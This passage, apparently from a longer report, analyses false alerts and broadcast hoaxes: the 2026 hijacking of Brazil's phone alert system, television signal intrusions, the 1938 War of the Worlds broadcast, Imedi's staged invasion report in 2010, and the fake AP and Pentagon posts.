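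The three rules do not apply to phone alerts. Researchers have shown that these alerts can be imitated, and 3GPP, which writes technical standards for mobile networks, published a study in 2023 of possible defences against false phone towers. The FCC has encouraged 3GPP to turn the study into practical recommendations, but as of June 2026 it had published nothing further on the subject.

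## The hijacking of Brazil's phone alert system, 2026

Late on 19 June 2026, someone used Brazil's national phone alert system, Defesa Civil Alerta, to send false warnings at the highest urgency level to several states. Most American hijackers had reached only the audience of a few stations or a single city.

Brazil began testing its phone alert system in 11 municipalities in August 2024 and extended it to the last region in October 2025, according to *Defesa Civil Alerta já emitiu mais de 4 mil avisos desde 2024* (Laboissière, 2026). The system uses cell broadcast, as American phone alerts do. A "severe" alert advises precautions, for example before heavy rain, while an "extreme" alert warns of immediate danger to life. Users can't turn off extreme alerts, which sound a siren even on a silenced phone and freeze the screen until the user closes the message. By 20 June the telecoms regulator,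 Anatel, had counted 2,507 alerts, 227 of them extreme, according to Correio Braziliense's *Susto na madrugada* (2026).

State teams send many of these alerts through a platform called IDAP. The national disaster centre, Cenad, warns state and municipal offices of risks, and their registered staff then issue the alerts. According to a government release republished by SB24Horas, officials registered by creating a login and password, filling in a form and attaching a letter in which a local authority named them as operators.

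### From 11:41 p.m. to 1:30 a.m.

The national civil defence secretariat gave the most precise timeline in a document it sent to the Federal Police, which Correio Braziliense's *Credenciais do Pará emitiram alerta falso* (2026) summarises. The table also includes the shutdown and the official statements.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:41 p.m., 19 June | A false extreme alert goes to Rio de Janeiro. |
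| 11:45 p.m. | The same account sends one to Curitiba, the capital of Paraná. |
| 1:20 to 1:23 a.m., 20 June | Another account sends the remaining alerts. |
| About 1:30 a.m. | Staff take the platform offline. |
| By 2:47 a.m. | Civil defence officials have confirmed an intrusion. |
| About 11 a.m. | The national civil defence secretary, Wolnei Wolff, speaks to journalists. |

Wolff counted ten false alerts, nine sent by cell broadcast and one by the older SMS system. If the timeline is right, eight of the ten went out in the three minutes after 1:20.

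Staff shut down the platform 109 minutes after the Rio alert. The intruder sent nothing for 95 of those minutes, between the Curitiba alert and the next one, and closing the platform during that gap would have prevented eight of the ten messages. Staff closed it within ten minutes of the 1:20 alert, so a quick shutdown was possible.

Officials have not explained publicly why the Rio and Curitiba alerts did not lead to a shutdown. The best clue is Wolff's statement on Saturday that technical staff had blocked an irregular registration, apparently created from Curitiba, but that others then appeared. The team seems to have treated the problem as one bad account. That was defensible late on a Friday night, because closing the platform would also have cut off real flood and landslide warnings. However, one account had sent alerts to two states within four minutes, which the platform was supposed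 to make impossible. This pointed to a fault in the platform that blocking an account could not repair. It is unclear when staff noticed the alerts or blocked the account, so some of the 95 minutes may have passed before anyone knew.

Nobody has published an exact time for the first denial. Officials had confirmed the intrusion by 2:47 a.m., apparently local time, when the news site Brasil 247 published *Defesa Civil confirma invasão após alerta com palavra “misantropia” atingir celulares* (Santos, 2026). The first denial therefore came at most 186 minutes after the alert for people in Rio and at most 87 minutes after it for those who received the later alerts. Officials do not seem to have sent a correction through the phone alert system, and they could not use it to send one once staff had closed the platform. Dallas had the same difficulty in 2017, when the only way to stop the sirens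 was to disconnect the whole system.

### Where the accounts disagree

On Saturday, Wolff said that the first alert had come from Paraná, according to Correio do Brasil's *Ataque Hacker à Defesa Civil* (2026). The document sent to the police shows the Rio alert four minutes before the Curitiba alert and links both to an account in Pará, a different state in the north. The document is better evidence because it gives times to the minute, and officials were still working out what had happened when Wolff spoke. He may also have meant the place the intruder seemed to connect from.

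The number of affected states depends on how they are counted. *O que falta esclarecer sobre o envio de alertas falsos* (Moraes, 2026) lists six state capitals (São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro, Salvador, Belo Horizonte, Curitiba and Rio Branco) and towns in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro, Mato Grosso do Sul and the Federal District. That makes seven states and the Federal District, and Bahia Notícias' *Governo do Brasil reformula sistema de alertas da Defesa Civil* gives the same total. Headlines about eight states probably counted the Federal District as one. An earlier article, *Entenda ponto a ponto a suposta invasão no sistema nacional* (Moraes, 2026), also includes Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe, which would add another state.

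Estimates of how many people received the alerts vary widely. aRede's *Falso alerta da Defesa Civil atingiu cerca de 30 milhões* (2026) gave a figure of about 30 million, while a senator's request for information mentioned "thousands". No official count supports either. Wolff said that the alerts had certainly affected millions, which is plausible given the cities on the list. According to The Record's *Suspected cyberattack triggers false emergency alerts across parts of Brazil*, authorities said they could not determine how many devices had received them. Cell broadcast needs no list of recipients, so any total must be estimated from the areas the masts covered.

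### Two accounts from Pará

According to the document sent to the police, the alerts went out under the credentials of two civil defence agents in Pará. This contradicted what officials had said a day earlier, when Wolff doubted that the messages came from any registered account.

Each account should have been able to alert only Pará. The document cites signs that an agent's account had operated "without the due territorial restriction", and describes this as more serious. Pará received no false alert. By 22 June nobody had explained why the restriction failed, and none of the security measures reported that month specifically addressed it.

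This second failure did much more damage than the first. With a working restriction, an intruder using one agent's stolen password could have sent alerts to only one state, but the password worked for São Paulo and Rio.

The police did not know whether the two agents had sent the alerts themselves or someone else had used their accounts. The government suspected intruders. According to Gabriel (2026), in *Defesa Civil aumenta segurança contra hackers e quer novo sistema*, investigators were looking into whether the passwords had leaked on the deep web, which search engines do not index. Matheus Puppe, a doctoral researcher in digital law, called the breach "basically social engineering", meaning that someone had got in by manipulating people. A leaked password would explain the known facts equally well.

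A profile on X claimed responsibility. Its owner claimed to be a "drugged teenager" and called the intrusion easy, according to *Ataque hacker à Defesa Civil expõe falhas do governo* (Rechmann, 2026). The claim of responsibility is unconfirmed, and anyone could have made it once the story was in the news.

### A siren with nothing to obey

Most of the messages contained the word "misantropia", which means hatred of humanity, or the variant "misantropi4". One announced an alien attack and added "humans, we have arrived". Another read "burros dms pprt", internet slang for something like "too dumb, seriously".

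The alert still frightened people, mainly because of the noise. Francisco Borges, a 71-year-old pensioner in Brasília who takes medication to sleep, told Correio Braziliense that his phone and his wife's woke him and that he barely slept again before dawn. The newspaper wrote that thousands of people had described surprise and apprehension. Many looked for an explanation, and "misantropia" became one of the most searched terms on Google in Brazil. This was a form of milling, though people were mostly trying to find out what the message meant. Anatel said in a statement that there was no reason for concern.

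The wording of Brazil's messages probably prevented much greater harm. Hawaii's false alert warned of a missile and told people to seek shelter. The Brazilian messages also came through an official channel with a siren reserved for emergency alerts, but they named no believable danger or place to avoid and didn't ask people to do anything. The intruder could have sent an evacuation order to a crowded hillside district or, with a general election due in October, a false instruction to voters. None of the system's safeguards contributed to the harmless outcome, which depended on what the intruder chose to write.

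José Milagre, a cybersecurity specialist quoted by Moraes, worried that people who lost confidence in the alerts might ignore real ones. Research on American tornado warnings suggests that people forgive more false alarms than officials expect. But a hijacked alert, unlike a wrong forecast, gives people a reason to doubt who is sending the next one. No published survey has measured how much Brazilians' trust changed. Phone settings may also matter, because users have to switch on severe alerts, which make up about 95% of the total. Anyone who leaves them off, or turns them off in annoyance, misses most warnings.

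### No named suspect by December

Wolff's ministry called in the Federal Police at once, and lawyers soon disagreed about the possible crime. Ilmar Muniz, a lawyer interviewed by Correio Braziliense, mentioned breaking into a computer device, which carries up to four years in prison, and disrupting a public service, which carries one to five. *Nota Oficial* (2026), from Paraná's justice department (Secretaria de Estado da Justiça e Cidadania), argued that the act could in theory fall under the anti-terrorism law, which carries 12 to 30 years.

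The terrorism argument looks weak. The passage the department cites covers seizing a means of communication to spread terror, but only when the motive is xenophobia or prejudice based on race, colour, ethnicity or religion. A message of hatred for all humanity does not obviously fit any of these.

The police do not appear to have publicly named a suspect or announced charges by early December 2026, so it remains unclear whether the Pará agents were victims or participants.

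The Senate has made little progress either. On 23 June Senator Damares Alves filed requests for information from two ministers about their response. *Requerimento n° 480, de 2026* (Alves, 2026), addressed to the justice minister, went to Senator Humberto Costa on 20 August for a report. *Requerimento n° 479, de 2026* (Alves, 2026) is addressed to the integration minister, who is responsible for civil defence. According to the latest entry in its record, from 23 June, it is waiting for a senator to handle it. Both requests first need a decision from the Senate's governing board, and neither record includes a minister's answer.

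### Reopening without the states

The alert service resumed on 21 June, but only Cenad could use it, so states had to ask Cenad to send their alerts. Tiago Schnorr, who coordinates monitoring and alerts at the national civil defence, said there was no deadline for restoring full service because staff were still testing it.

Over the following days the ministry restricted access to the platform to its internal network. It also added a second login step through gov.br, the government's identity service, which sends a code to the registered user's phone. Bahia Notícias reported on 25 June that states would regain access gradually through an encrypted virtual private network. The ministry also planned to change every password and to move to a new platform in July. Wolff said work on a more secure version had begun before the breach.

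According to Gabriel, the gov.br check alone would have prevented the intrusion. That is probably right if the intruder had only leaked passwords, but the check would not have stopped an agent who sent the messages personally, or an intruder who persuaded an agent to read out the code. A working territorial restriction would have limited the damage in all three cases.

It is unclear how much of this plan the ministry completed. No public announcement seems to confirm that the new platform launched in July or that the states regained direct access. Slides from August by the Secretaria Nacional de Proteção e Defesa Civil (2026) still call the platform IDAP, though a new version could have kept the name. According to the slides, its alert routes include digital television, radio, WhatsApp and social media as well as phones. An intruder with a valid account might therefore be able to send a false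 warning by several routes at once and make it seem independently confirmed. Cenad could use the same routes to publish a correction widely, provided that it did not have to close the platform first.

### What central control costs in a flood

Sending every alert through Cenad means that a second person, in another office, reads each message before it goes out. That person would have rejected "misantropia" at once and might also catch an honest mistake like Hawaii's. A believable request from a stolen state account would be harder to spot, so Cenad would need to phone the state to check it.

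Central control slows alerts. Normally, the office that sees a river rising can send the alert itself. Under central control, it must send a request to Brasília, where someone must read and check it before sending the alert. On an ordinary day this might add only a few minutes. Laboissière reports more than 4,000 alerts by 25 November, which suggests about 1,500 since the breach, or nine or ten a day. This estimate is rough, because she puts extreme alerts at 5% of the total, or about 200, fewer than the 227 that Anatel had already counted in June. But severe storms tend to produce many alerts at once, and several states could be asking for help at the same moment, so the delay could be longer.

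São Paulo adopted the technology after rains in February 2023 killed 65 people in and around São Sebastião, on its coast. In a landslide, whether people get out of their houses could depend on an alert not spending a few minutes in a queue. The 2026 breach came just before a season in which the government expected more disasters. By August, the national secretariat was preparing for the effects of El Niño in 2026 and 2027 and holding regional workshops, with priority for the Amazon, the Pantanal wetlands and the south.

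The figures for alerts since June show that the system stayed in heavy use, but they don't show whether any warning arrived late. Checking that would require the ministry to publish when each state requested an alert and when the alert was sent.

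## Television intrusions and staged news broadcasts, 1938 to 2010

The hijacker in Brazil needed only working login details to reach phones in several states. Before broadcasters connected their equipment to the internet, an intruder needed special equipment, the knowledge to use it and usually a position close to the target. Four such television takeovers between 1977 and 2007 puzzled viewers more than they frightened them. Broadcasters scared many more people with staged news, first in Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* and then in a fake Georgian television report of a Russian invasion in 2010.

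### Four stolen signals

On the evening of Saturday 26 November 1977, a distorted voice replaced the sound of a news bulletin on Southern Television, the commercial station for part of southern England, while the pictures continued. The speaker claimed to represent the "Ashtar Galactic Command" and urged humanity to give up its weapons and live in peace. The normal sound returned after five and a half minutes. Hundreds of people phoned about the message, and Southern apologised on air later that evening. Nobody has identified the speaker.

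The broadcast was vulnerable at Hannington, in Hampshire, where a transmitter picked up the signal from another at Rowridge, on the Isle of Wight, and sent it out again. Someone set up a small transmitter near Hannington, which relayed that signal instead. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a transmitter ten times closer can produce the same signal with a hundredth of the power. The intruder could therefore use a small station, but had to be near the mast and know how it received its programmes.

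The next case needed much more powerful equipment. At 12:32 a.m. on 27 April 1986, a text message replaced a film on HBO, an American pay-television channel. The sender, who called himself Captain Midnight, complained about the price HBO charged owners of home satellite dishes. The message stayed up for four and a half minutes on HBO's feed for the eastern half of the country. That feed served more than half of the channel's 14.6 million subscribers, though far fewer must have been watching after midnight.

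Captain Midnight was John MacDougall, an electrical engineer who owned a satellite dish business in Florida. He also worked at a station that sent programmes up to satellites, and he used its equipment to overpower HBO's signal. Distance mattered less here, because a satellite can receive signals from a whole continent. But few stations had a dish and transmitter strong enough to do this, which shortened the investigators' list of suspects. A member of the public also reported overhearing a man talk about the prank on a pay phone. MacDougall pleaded guilty and received a $5,000 fine and a year's probation.

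His offence was a misdemeanour at the time. Later in 1986 Congress made it a felony to interfere intentionally or maliciously with a communications or weather satellite, or to obstruct its transmissions, without the operator's authority. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. In 1990 a jury convicted Thomas Haynie, an employee of the Christian Broadcasting Network, under this law for replacing the Playboy Channel's signal with a religious message in 1987.

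The law did not cover links on the ground, such as the ones intruders took over in Chicago on 22 November 1987. During the sports segment of WGN-TV's evening news, viewers saw a person in a mask of Max Headroom, a fictional computer-generated television host, swaying to a loud buzz. WGN's engineers got their signal back after about 17 seconds. Two hours later the masked figure interrupted an episode of *Doctor Who* on another station, WTTW, for about 90 seconds. This time he spoke in a distorted voice, mocking WGN, and at the end someone hit his bare buttocks with a fly swatter. WTTW had no engineer at its transmitter who could cut him off.

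The intruders had apparently overpowered the narrow radio beams that carried each station's programmes from its studio to a transmitter on top of a skyscraper. That required the right equipment and a clear line of sight to the receiver, probably from a tall building. The authorities never caught them, and the normal five-year limit on federal charges ran out in 1992.

On the morning of 17 June 2007, a public television programme was showing live views of the countryside when a nuclear explosion appeared to go off in the Krkonoše mountains. Members of the Czech art group Ztohoven had gone to the site of a remote camera and replaced its pictures with their own. The broadcast caused no general alarm. Prosecutors charged members of the group with spreading false alarming news, and a court acquitted them in March 2008. By then the National Gallery in Prague had given Ztohoven a prize for young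 artists.

The explosion was the only one of these messages that showed a believable danger, and it had no warning tone, announcer or instructions. Viewers who changed channel would have found ordinary programmes. As in Brazil, the choice of content limited the harm. The technology of the time also kept most takeovers small, because an intruder on the ground could reach only the area served by one link or camera. By 2013, however, someone overseas could put the same false zombie warning on stations in several American states.

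### A play that sounded like the news

Broadcasters who stage fake news broadcasts do not have these difficulties, because they are authorized to use a real channel and know what their own bulletins sound like.

Orson Welles, then 23, and the Mercury Theatre performed *The War of the Worlds* on the CBS radio network on Sunday 30 October 1938. Humanities' *The Fake News of Orson Welles* (2018) describes an opening in which an announcer introduced the company, its usual theme music played, and Welles read a prologue that set the events in 1939. The play then imitated a music programme. An announcer presented a dance band at a New York hotel, and bulletins interrupted the music to report explosions on Mars, then a supposed meteorite at Grover's Mill, New Jersey, and eventually an invading army.

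According to Marguerite Rippy, a scholar of Welles's work, the return to the music between bulletins made listeners feel that more time had passed than really had. This probably made the story more believable, because the Martians landed and devastated New Jersey within about 40 minutes, an implausibly short time.

Listeners were also used to real interruptions. Weeks earlier, American networks had repeatedly broken into programmes with news of the Munich crisis, when Hitler demanded part of Czechoslovakia. *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"* (Potter, 2003), an article on the letters the FCC received, reports other reasons frightened listeners gave researchers: the actors played professors, military officers and a secretary of the interior, speakers whom people respected, and the places were familiar, especially to listeners in New York and New Jersey.

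Most frightened listeners did not think that Martians had landed. A. Brad Schwartz, a historian who wrote a book about the broadcast, told Princeton University (2018) that the programme played on fears they already had, such as a Nazi attack or the biblical apocalypse. Someone who caught a few sentences about gas and burning towns could easily assume that a German army was attacking, without believing in Martians.

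CBS identified the programme as a play four times during the hour, but many people missed the first announcement, and the next came only at the break about 40 minutes in. In the trade magazine Broadcasting (1940), Hadley Cantril, the Princeton psychologist who made the best-known study of the event, analysed two listener surveys. In a CBS survey of 920 listeners, 42% said they had tuned in late, as did 61% in a survey by the American Institute of Public Opinion, George Gallup's polling organisation. In both surveys, latecomers were much more likely than others to take the play for news.

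The two surveys agree about late tuning, and listeners had a good reason for it. A much more popular comedy programme starring the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen was on at the same time, and some of its listeners changed stations after the first act. However, interviewers spoke to respondents after newspapers had made believers look foolish, so some may have said they tuned in late as an excuse.

The CBS survey found 54 people who heard the start of the play and still believed it was real. A few had paid no attention to the announcements, but 33 thought that real bulletins had interrupted the play. They had understood the disclaimer but concluded that it no longer applied. An opening notice can do little for such listeners, because a real emergency would interrupt a play.

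Some people tuned in only after friends, relatives or neighbours phoned to tell them about an invasion, so they had been told it was real before they heard any of the programme. Schwartz says that the most extreme reactions often came from these listeners.

### Did a million people panic?

Cantril's *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) made the panic famous. According to *Radio*, Time's review of the book, he estimated that 6 million people heard the broadcast, 1.7 million believed it was news and 1.2 million were frightened. Media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, relying on different kinds of evidence, argued in Slate (2013) that the panic was almost too small to measure.

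| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Hooper ratings service, calls to 5,000 homes on the night | 2% had the play on; none called it a news broadcast |
| Cantril, audience | 6 million |
| Cantril, people who believed it was news | 1.7 million |
| Cantril, people who felt frightened | 1.2 million |
| Schwartz, 1,974 surviving letters about the broadcast | 6 writers had fled their homes; at least 13 more were ready to |
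| Pooley and Socolow, "generous" estimate of people who fled outside | Fewer than 50 |

Cantril took his audience figure mainly from a survey that American Institute of Public Opinion interviewers carried out six weeks after the broadcast. He admitted that its estimate was more than twice as large as any other. He preferred it because it included small communities and homes without telephones, which Hooper's callers could not reach. That was a reasonable argument in 1938, but he also acknowledged that newspaper stories might have influenced the answers, and people like to have been present at a famous event.

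Hooper's callers rang people during the programme, so memory could not distort the answers. If 2% of the country's roughly 130 million people were listening, the audience was about 2.6 million, less than half of Cantril's figure. Hooper's other result is more damaging to Cantril. About 100 homes had the play on, and if Cantril's proportions were right, more than a quarter of those listeners should have thought it was news. None told Hooper that they were listening to a news broadcast. Some may have simply named the station, and a terrified person may not have answered the phone, but that would hardly explain why nobody reported hearing news.

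According to Time, Cantril's regional figures show that 80% of listeners in the South and 72% in the Midwest felt frightened. These figures are inconsistent with a national total of 1.2 million frightened people out of 6 million listeners, or 20%. They would make sense if they covered only the 1.7 million people who thought the play was news, since 1.2 million is about 70% of that group. If so, Time made the fear seem several times more common than Cantril had found.

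Researchers under Cantril interviewed 135 people in detail, but they had picked 100 of them because the broadcast had upset them, and most lived near Princeton. The interviews can therefore help explain why frightened people believed the play, but not how many such people there were. One interviewee, a student, heard the bulletins while driving back to college from a date in Poughkeepsie, New York. He decided that everyone around Princeton was already dead, turned back and drove 45 miles in 35 minutes to rescue his girlfriend. He was driving away from the reported invasion, but to save someone else, so even though he was terrified, he did not panic in the sense that disaster researchers use.

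Pooley and Socolow's sharpest criticism is that Cantril treated people who were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited" as people who panicked. Radio dramas frightened listeners every week. Even the publisher's summary of Cantril's *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) describes a million people as frightened but only several thousand as running into the streets, driving away or calling the police.

There is also little evidence of serious harm. Cantril's own researchers checked a rumour that a Newark hospital had treated several people for shock and found that it was false. Six New York hospitals had no record of cases caused by the broadcast. Newspapers reported people running and praying in the streets, and the *Daily News* put the panic on its front page hours after the play ended. But that paper's radio editor, who crossed Manhattan by taxi as the play ended, remembered deserted streets.

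Pooley and Socolow blame the newspapers for inventing much of the panic. Radio had taken much of the papers' advertising during the Depression, so they had an interest in showing that radio could not be trusted with news. That motive doesn't prove that any particular story was false. How quickly the papers dropped the subject is better evidence that they exaggerated the panic. The media scholar W. Joseph Campbell found that most moved it off their front pages within a day or two, though a nationwide panic would have given them weeks of material.

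The sceptics' best numbers come from Schwartz's research. *Fake News and False Memories*, Socolow's review of Schwartz's book in Reason, reports that only six of nearly 2,000 letter writers described fleeing. *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (Pooley and Socolow, 2018) later suggested a national total of fewer than 50. The evidence seems too weak to support that figure, because letter writers are not a random sample and people who fled had reason to be embarrassed about telling CBS. Socolow himself conceded in an interview with WNYC Studios that accurate audience numbers do not exist.

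Some signs of alarm are hard to dismiss. Newspapers reported that New York police headquarters received more than 2,000 calls in 15 minutes, and *The New York Times* counted 875 calls to its own switchboard. The city manager of Trenton, New Jersey, who had no newspaper sales to gain by exaggerating, complained to the FCC that the broadcast had crippled the police department's communications for about three hours. Probably a minority of a modest audience felt real fear, mostly for a short time, and very few people fled.

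Many of the others were milling. They looked out of the window, turned the dial to see whether another station had the story, or checked the radio listings in the newspaper. Checking worked much better than it did in Hawaii 80 years later, because every other network was broadcasting its usual programmes, whereas Hawaii's false alert appeared on phones, television and radio at the same time.

People who went to check the story could also appear to be panicking. Two Princeton professors and others drove towards Grover's Mill to find the meteorite they had heard about. After visiting the village, Schwartz concluded that a few cars could cause a traffic jam in such a small place, and that reporters could easily have mistaken the sightseers for people trying to escape.

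### No punishment for Welles

Most of the people who wrote to Welles and CBS had enjoyed the play. Of 1,770 letters to the network's main station, 1,086 were complimentary. Mail to the FCC was more critical, with roughly 40% of more than 600 messages in favour. Many of the letters that Schwartz read came from people who were alarmed less by the play than by the exaggerated reports of panic, and who feared that democracy could not survive if radio could lie so convincingly.

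The FCC's chairman, Frank McNinch, called the heads of the three main networks to Washington to discuss words such as "flash" and "bulletin" in fictional programmes, according to WETA's *Washingtonians React to the "War of the Worlds"* (2013). They agreed informally to stop using fictional news flashes. The commission issued no new rule and did not punish CBS or Welles.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not adopt a formal rule against broadcast hoaxes until 1992. The rule forbids stations to broadcast false information about a crime or catastrophe if they know it is false, can foresee that it will cause substantial public harm, and do cause such harm. The FCC presumes that a programme poses no foreseeable harm if it carries a disclaimer that clearly labels it as fiction and is presented in a reasonable way. How the disclaimer is presented matters a great deal, as shown by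 the 33 listeners who thought that the news had interrupted Welles's play.

### An invasion on the evening news, 2010

On Saturday 13 March 2010, Georgia's Imedi television broadcast a staged 30-minute news report in which a studio presenter said that Russian tanks were advancing on the capital, Tbilisi, and that President Mikheil Saakashvili was dead. In the story, the killing of the leader of South Ossetia, a Russian-backed breakaway region, gave Moscow a reason to invade, and Georgian opposition politicians sided with the invaders.

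Imedi told viewers at the start that they were about to see a "simulation" of what might happen. Civil.ge's *Fake Report on Renewed War Triggers Panic, Anger on Imedi TV* describes this notice as brief and says no label appeared on screen during the report. Iremashvili (2010), in *Georgia*, gives an account more favorable to the station, with clear warnings before and after the report. Both accounts can be true, and a viewer who tuned in five minutes late would have seen nothing to show that the report was fiction until it ended.

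Imedi's broadcast carried an on-screen caption that made matters worse. Human Rights House quotes it as announcing the "mobilization of the occupying forces" and the combat readiness of a Russian unit at Akhalgori. Imedi could have used the caption to keep the word "simulation" on screen throughout. Radio in 1938 could not have given a continuous warning without spoiling the play.

Mobile phone networks failed for several minutes as viewers tried to find out what was happening, and calls to the ambulance service rose sharply. Reuters reported that residents rushed into the streets and that a cinema in Tbilisi emptied. In *Spoof Report of Russian Attack Causes Panic in Georgia*, The Moscow Times described long queues at petrol stations and cash machines and reported that the president's grandmother was among those frightened. A crowd gathered outside Imedi's studios the same evening.

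The broadcast also caused alarm across the conflict line in Tskhinvali, the South Ossetian capital, where some people follow Georgian television for early warning of another war, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *When we were at war*. They heard on Imedi that their own leader had died and that tanks were on the move. So many people phoned one another that the town's phone lines nearly failed too.

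Three deaths have been linked to the broadcast. A 50-year-old man and the mother of a serving soldier had fatal heart attacks while watching, and a 75-year-old refugee from an earlier war had a stroke and died days later. Nobody can prove that the broadcast caused the deaths, but sudden terror can bring on a heart attack.

Officials and reporters described the night as a panic, but the sceptics' questions about 1938 apply here too. No researcher surveyed a representative sample of Georgians, and queuing for petrol and cash or trying to phone family is sensible if an army is on its way. Still, the evidence of widespread fear is much stronger than it is for 1938. The phone networks failed, which is harder to exaggerate than a newspaper anecdote, and accounts from both sides of the conflict agree.

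### What made the report believable

In August 2008 Russia had defeated Georgia in a five-day war over South Ossetia and sent tanks to within 45 kilometres of Tbilisi. Imedi's viewers therefore only had to believe that the Russians had come back, whereas Welles's listeners had to imagine an invasion or reinterpret Martians as Germans.

Imedi's fake report used real footage. Viewers saw Russian warplanes in old footage of the 2008 war (Bos, 2010, *Georgia Panics After Fake Report About Russian Invasion*). Imedi also used archive footage of foreign diplomats, and it laid a Georgian voice-over on footage of Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, so that he appeared to announce a military operation. This required only an editing suite and an interpreter's voice, which viewers were used to hearing on real news. Twelve years later, forgers used AI to make a president appear to say invented words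 on a hijacked Ukrainian channel.

Imedi broadcast the report in its usual news slot, with a news studio and presenter. Many Georgians saw the station as close to the government. Viewers might have been more doubtful if a hostile channel had announced the president's death, but a friendly one had no obvious reason to lie about it. The plot also fitted the politics of the time, with elections due in Tbilisi in May and the opposition already suspected of being too friendly to Moscow. Opposition leaders accused the station of trying to discredit them, which may have been the story's purpose.

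Checking the news was harder than in 1938. The phones failed when people most needed them, and many people would expect a dead network at the start of a war. People who did get through often reached someone who had seen the same programme or heard about it from a neighbour, and who could repeat the news of the invasion without mentioning the opening notice.

The most dangerous misunderstanding may have been among Georgian soldiers, some of whom reportedly took up defensive positions after hearing the false report of an invasion. Russian troops were stationed near Akhalgori, and a nervous soldier on either side could have caused a real incident.

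### A slow correction and a soft ruling

Imedi's closing notice, about 30 minutes after the opening one, was technically a correction on the same channel, but it did not reach people who had already run outside or were queuing for petrol. The president's spokeswoman responded publicly roughly 90 minutes after the report began, and Imedi broadcast an apology for the alarm about two hours after the start. A government employee had earlier texted foreign journalists "Not true", but by then the Russian news agency Interfax had begun to report the invasion as fact.

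President Saakashvili partly defended the programme the next day, calling it unpleasant but very close to what could happen. That made his office's criticism of the station less convincing. Protesters gathered in Tbilisi and accused him of being behind the hoax.

A recording then appeared online in which a man, supposedly Imedi's head, Giorgi Arveladze, said that the president had opposed a warning notice because it would weaken the effect. Arveladze denied that the conversation had taken place and accused Russian intelligence of splicing the recording together from other calls. One Georgian analyst judged it close to authentic. The public had no way to settle the matter, and the denial came from the head of a station that had just broadcast a fake war.

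Within two days, on 15 March, Georgia's broadcasting regulator, the National Communications Commission, gave Imedi five days to apologise on its prime-time news and tell viewers which rules it had broken. The station complied on 20 March and also apologised to the diplomats whose footage it had used, according to Civil.ge's *Imedi TV Apologizes Again*. Critics thought the ruling too soft and wanted a fine, since Imedi had apologised before the commission told it to.

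The order did at least put the correction in the same news programme whose credibility the hoax had relied on, where many of the same viewers would see it, though a week late. It did not require an on-screen label in future simulations, which would have fixed the main fault. Arveladze accepted the ruling but refused to resign or dismiss any of the journalists involved, according to Caucasian Knot's *Georgia's Communications Commission compels "Imedi" to apologize for "special report"*. He said they had only wanted to warn the public about the danger facing the country.

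## False statements through news agencies, and a fake image of the Pentagon

Imedi's staged invasion relied on the authority of the station's own news programme. News agencies have wider authority because newsrooms, traders and governments routinely repeat their reports or act on them. Intruders published false statements under the names of news agencies in the United States in 2013, Qatar in 2017 and Poland in 2024. In 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon looked like breaking news but did not come through an official channel.

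Someone in authority denied each falsehood within about an hour after it began to spread widely. Three of the denials worked. In the Gulf, several of Qatar's neighbours rejected the denial and kept using the false statement, and 12 days later they closed their borders to Qatar.

### Six minutes on Wall Street, 2013

At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April 2013, the main Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) posted: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." Intruders had taken over the account, which had nearly two million followers. According to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013), someone had earlier targeted AP's corporate network with phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords.

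The US stock market reacted almost at once. *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking* (Silverstein, 2013) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell from 14,697 to 14,549, about 1%, between 1:08 and 1:10, and had recovered by 1:13. Other reports put the fall at anywhere from 130 to more than 150 points. Oil prices also dropped, and investors moved money into government bonds. One trader called it "pure chaos", according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*.

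AP issued a statement at 1:12, reprinted in The Washington Times (2013), that the tweet was false. The first denial therefore came at most five minutes after the tweet. On Silverstein's figures, the Dow had stopped falling two minutes before that statement. Some traders may have heard an informal denial earlier, but they also had good ways to check for themselves. *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (DW) pointed out that the explosions never appeared on AP's news wire, which would almost certainly have carried an attack on the White House. Reporters were also inside the building, waiting for the daily briefing. AP's own White House correspondent, Julie Pace, told them about the hack, and the president's press secretary said he had just been with Obama.

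Twitter suspended AP's account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The suspension stopped the intruders but also kept AP from posting a correction on the account that had carried the tweet. Dallas and Brazil later had the same difficulty.

Despite the quick recovery, people who sold at 1:10 took a loss, and anyone who had known the tweet was coming could have made a lot of money.

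### A picture with no official channel, 2023

At about 8:42 a.m. on 22 May 2023, a Twitter account that called itself a news organisation posted a picture of smoke beside a white building and said the building was the Pentagon (Saliba, *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion go*, 2023). Experts said AI had probably generated the picture, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023).

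The account had a blue tick, which had once meant that Twitter had checked who owned an account, but by 2023 anyone could buy one. NBC Palm Springs reported that other accounts with ticks shared the picture, including one that falsely claimed a connection with Bloomberg News (*‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion*, 2023). A Russian state news outlet repeated the claim and later deleted its post, according to West Hawaii Today (2023).

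The picture spread widely soon after the stock market opened at 9:30. *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*, an AP fact check republished by Dogwood, reports that the S&P 500 share index fell 0.3% while gold and government bonds rose slightly. The Express Tribune's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) reports falls of 0.15% in the S&P 500 and about 80 points in the Dow. The S&P figures may differ because one is measured from that morning's level and the other from the previous day's close.

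Arlington County's fire department and the Pentagon's police force announced on Twitter that there was "NO explosion or incident" at or near the building. Kertscher, a fact-checker at PolitiFact, says the fire department posted just before 10:30 and credits local authorities with debunking the report within 20 minutes. He must be counting from when the picture began to spread widely, because it had first been posted about 105 minutes earlier.

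| | AP account, 2013 | Pentagon picture, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Hijacked channel | Counterfeit announcement |
| Content | One sentence of text | Picture, probably AI-made, with a caption |
| Source | AP's genuine account | Accounts with blue ticks and no official link |
| First post | 1:07 p.m. | About 8:42 a.m. |
| Market fall | About 1% (Dow) | 0.3% at most (S&P 500) |
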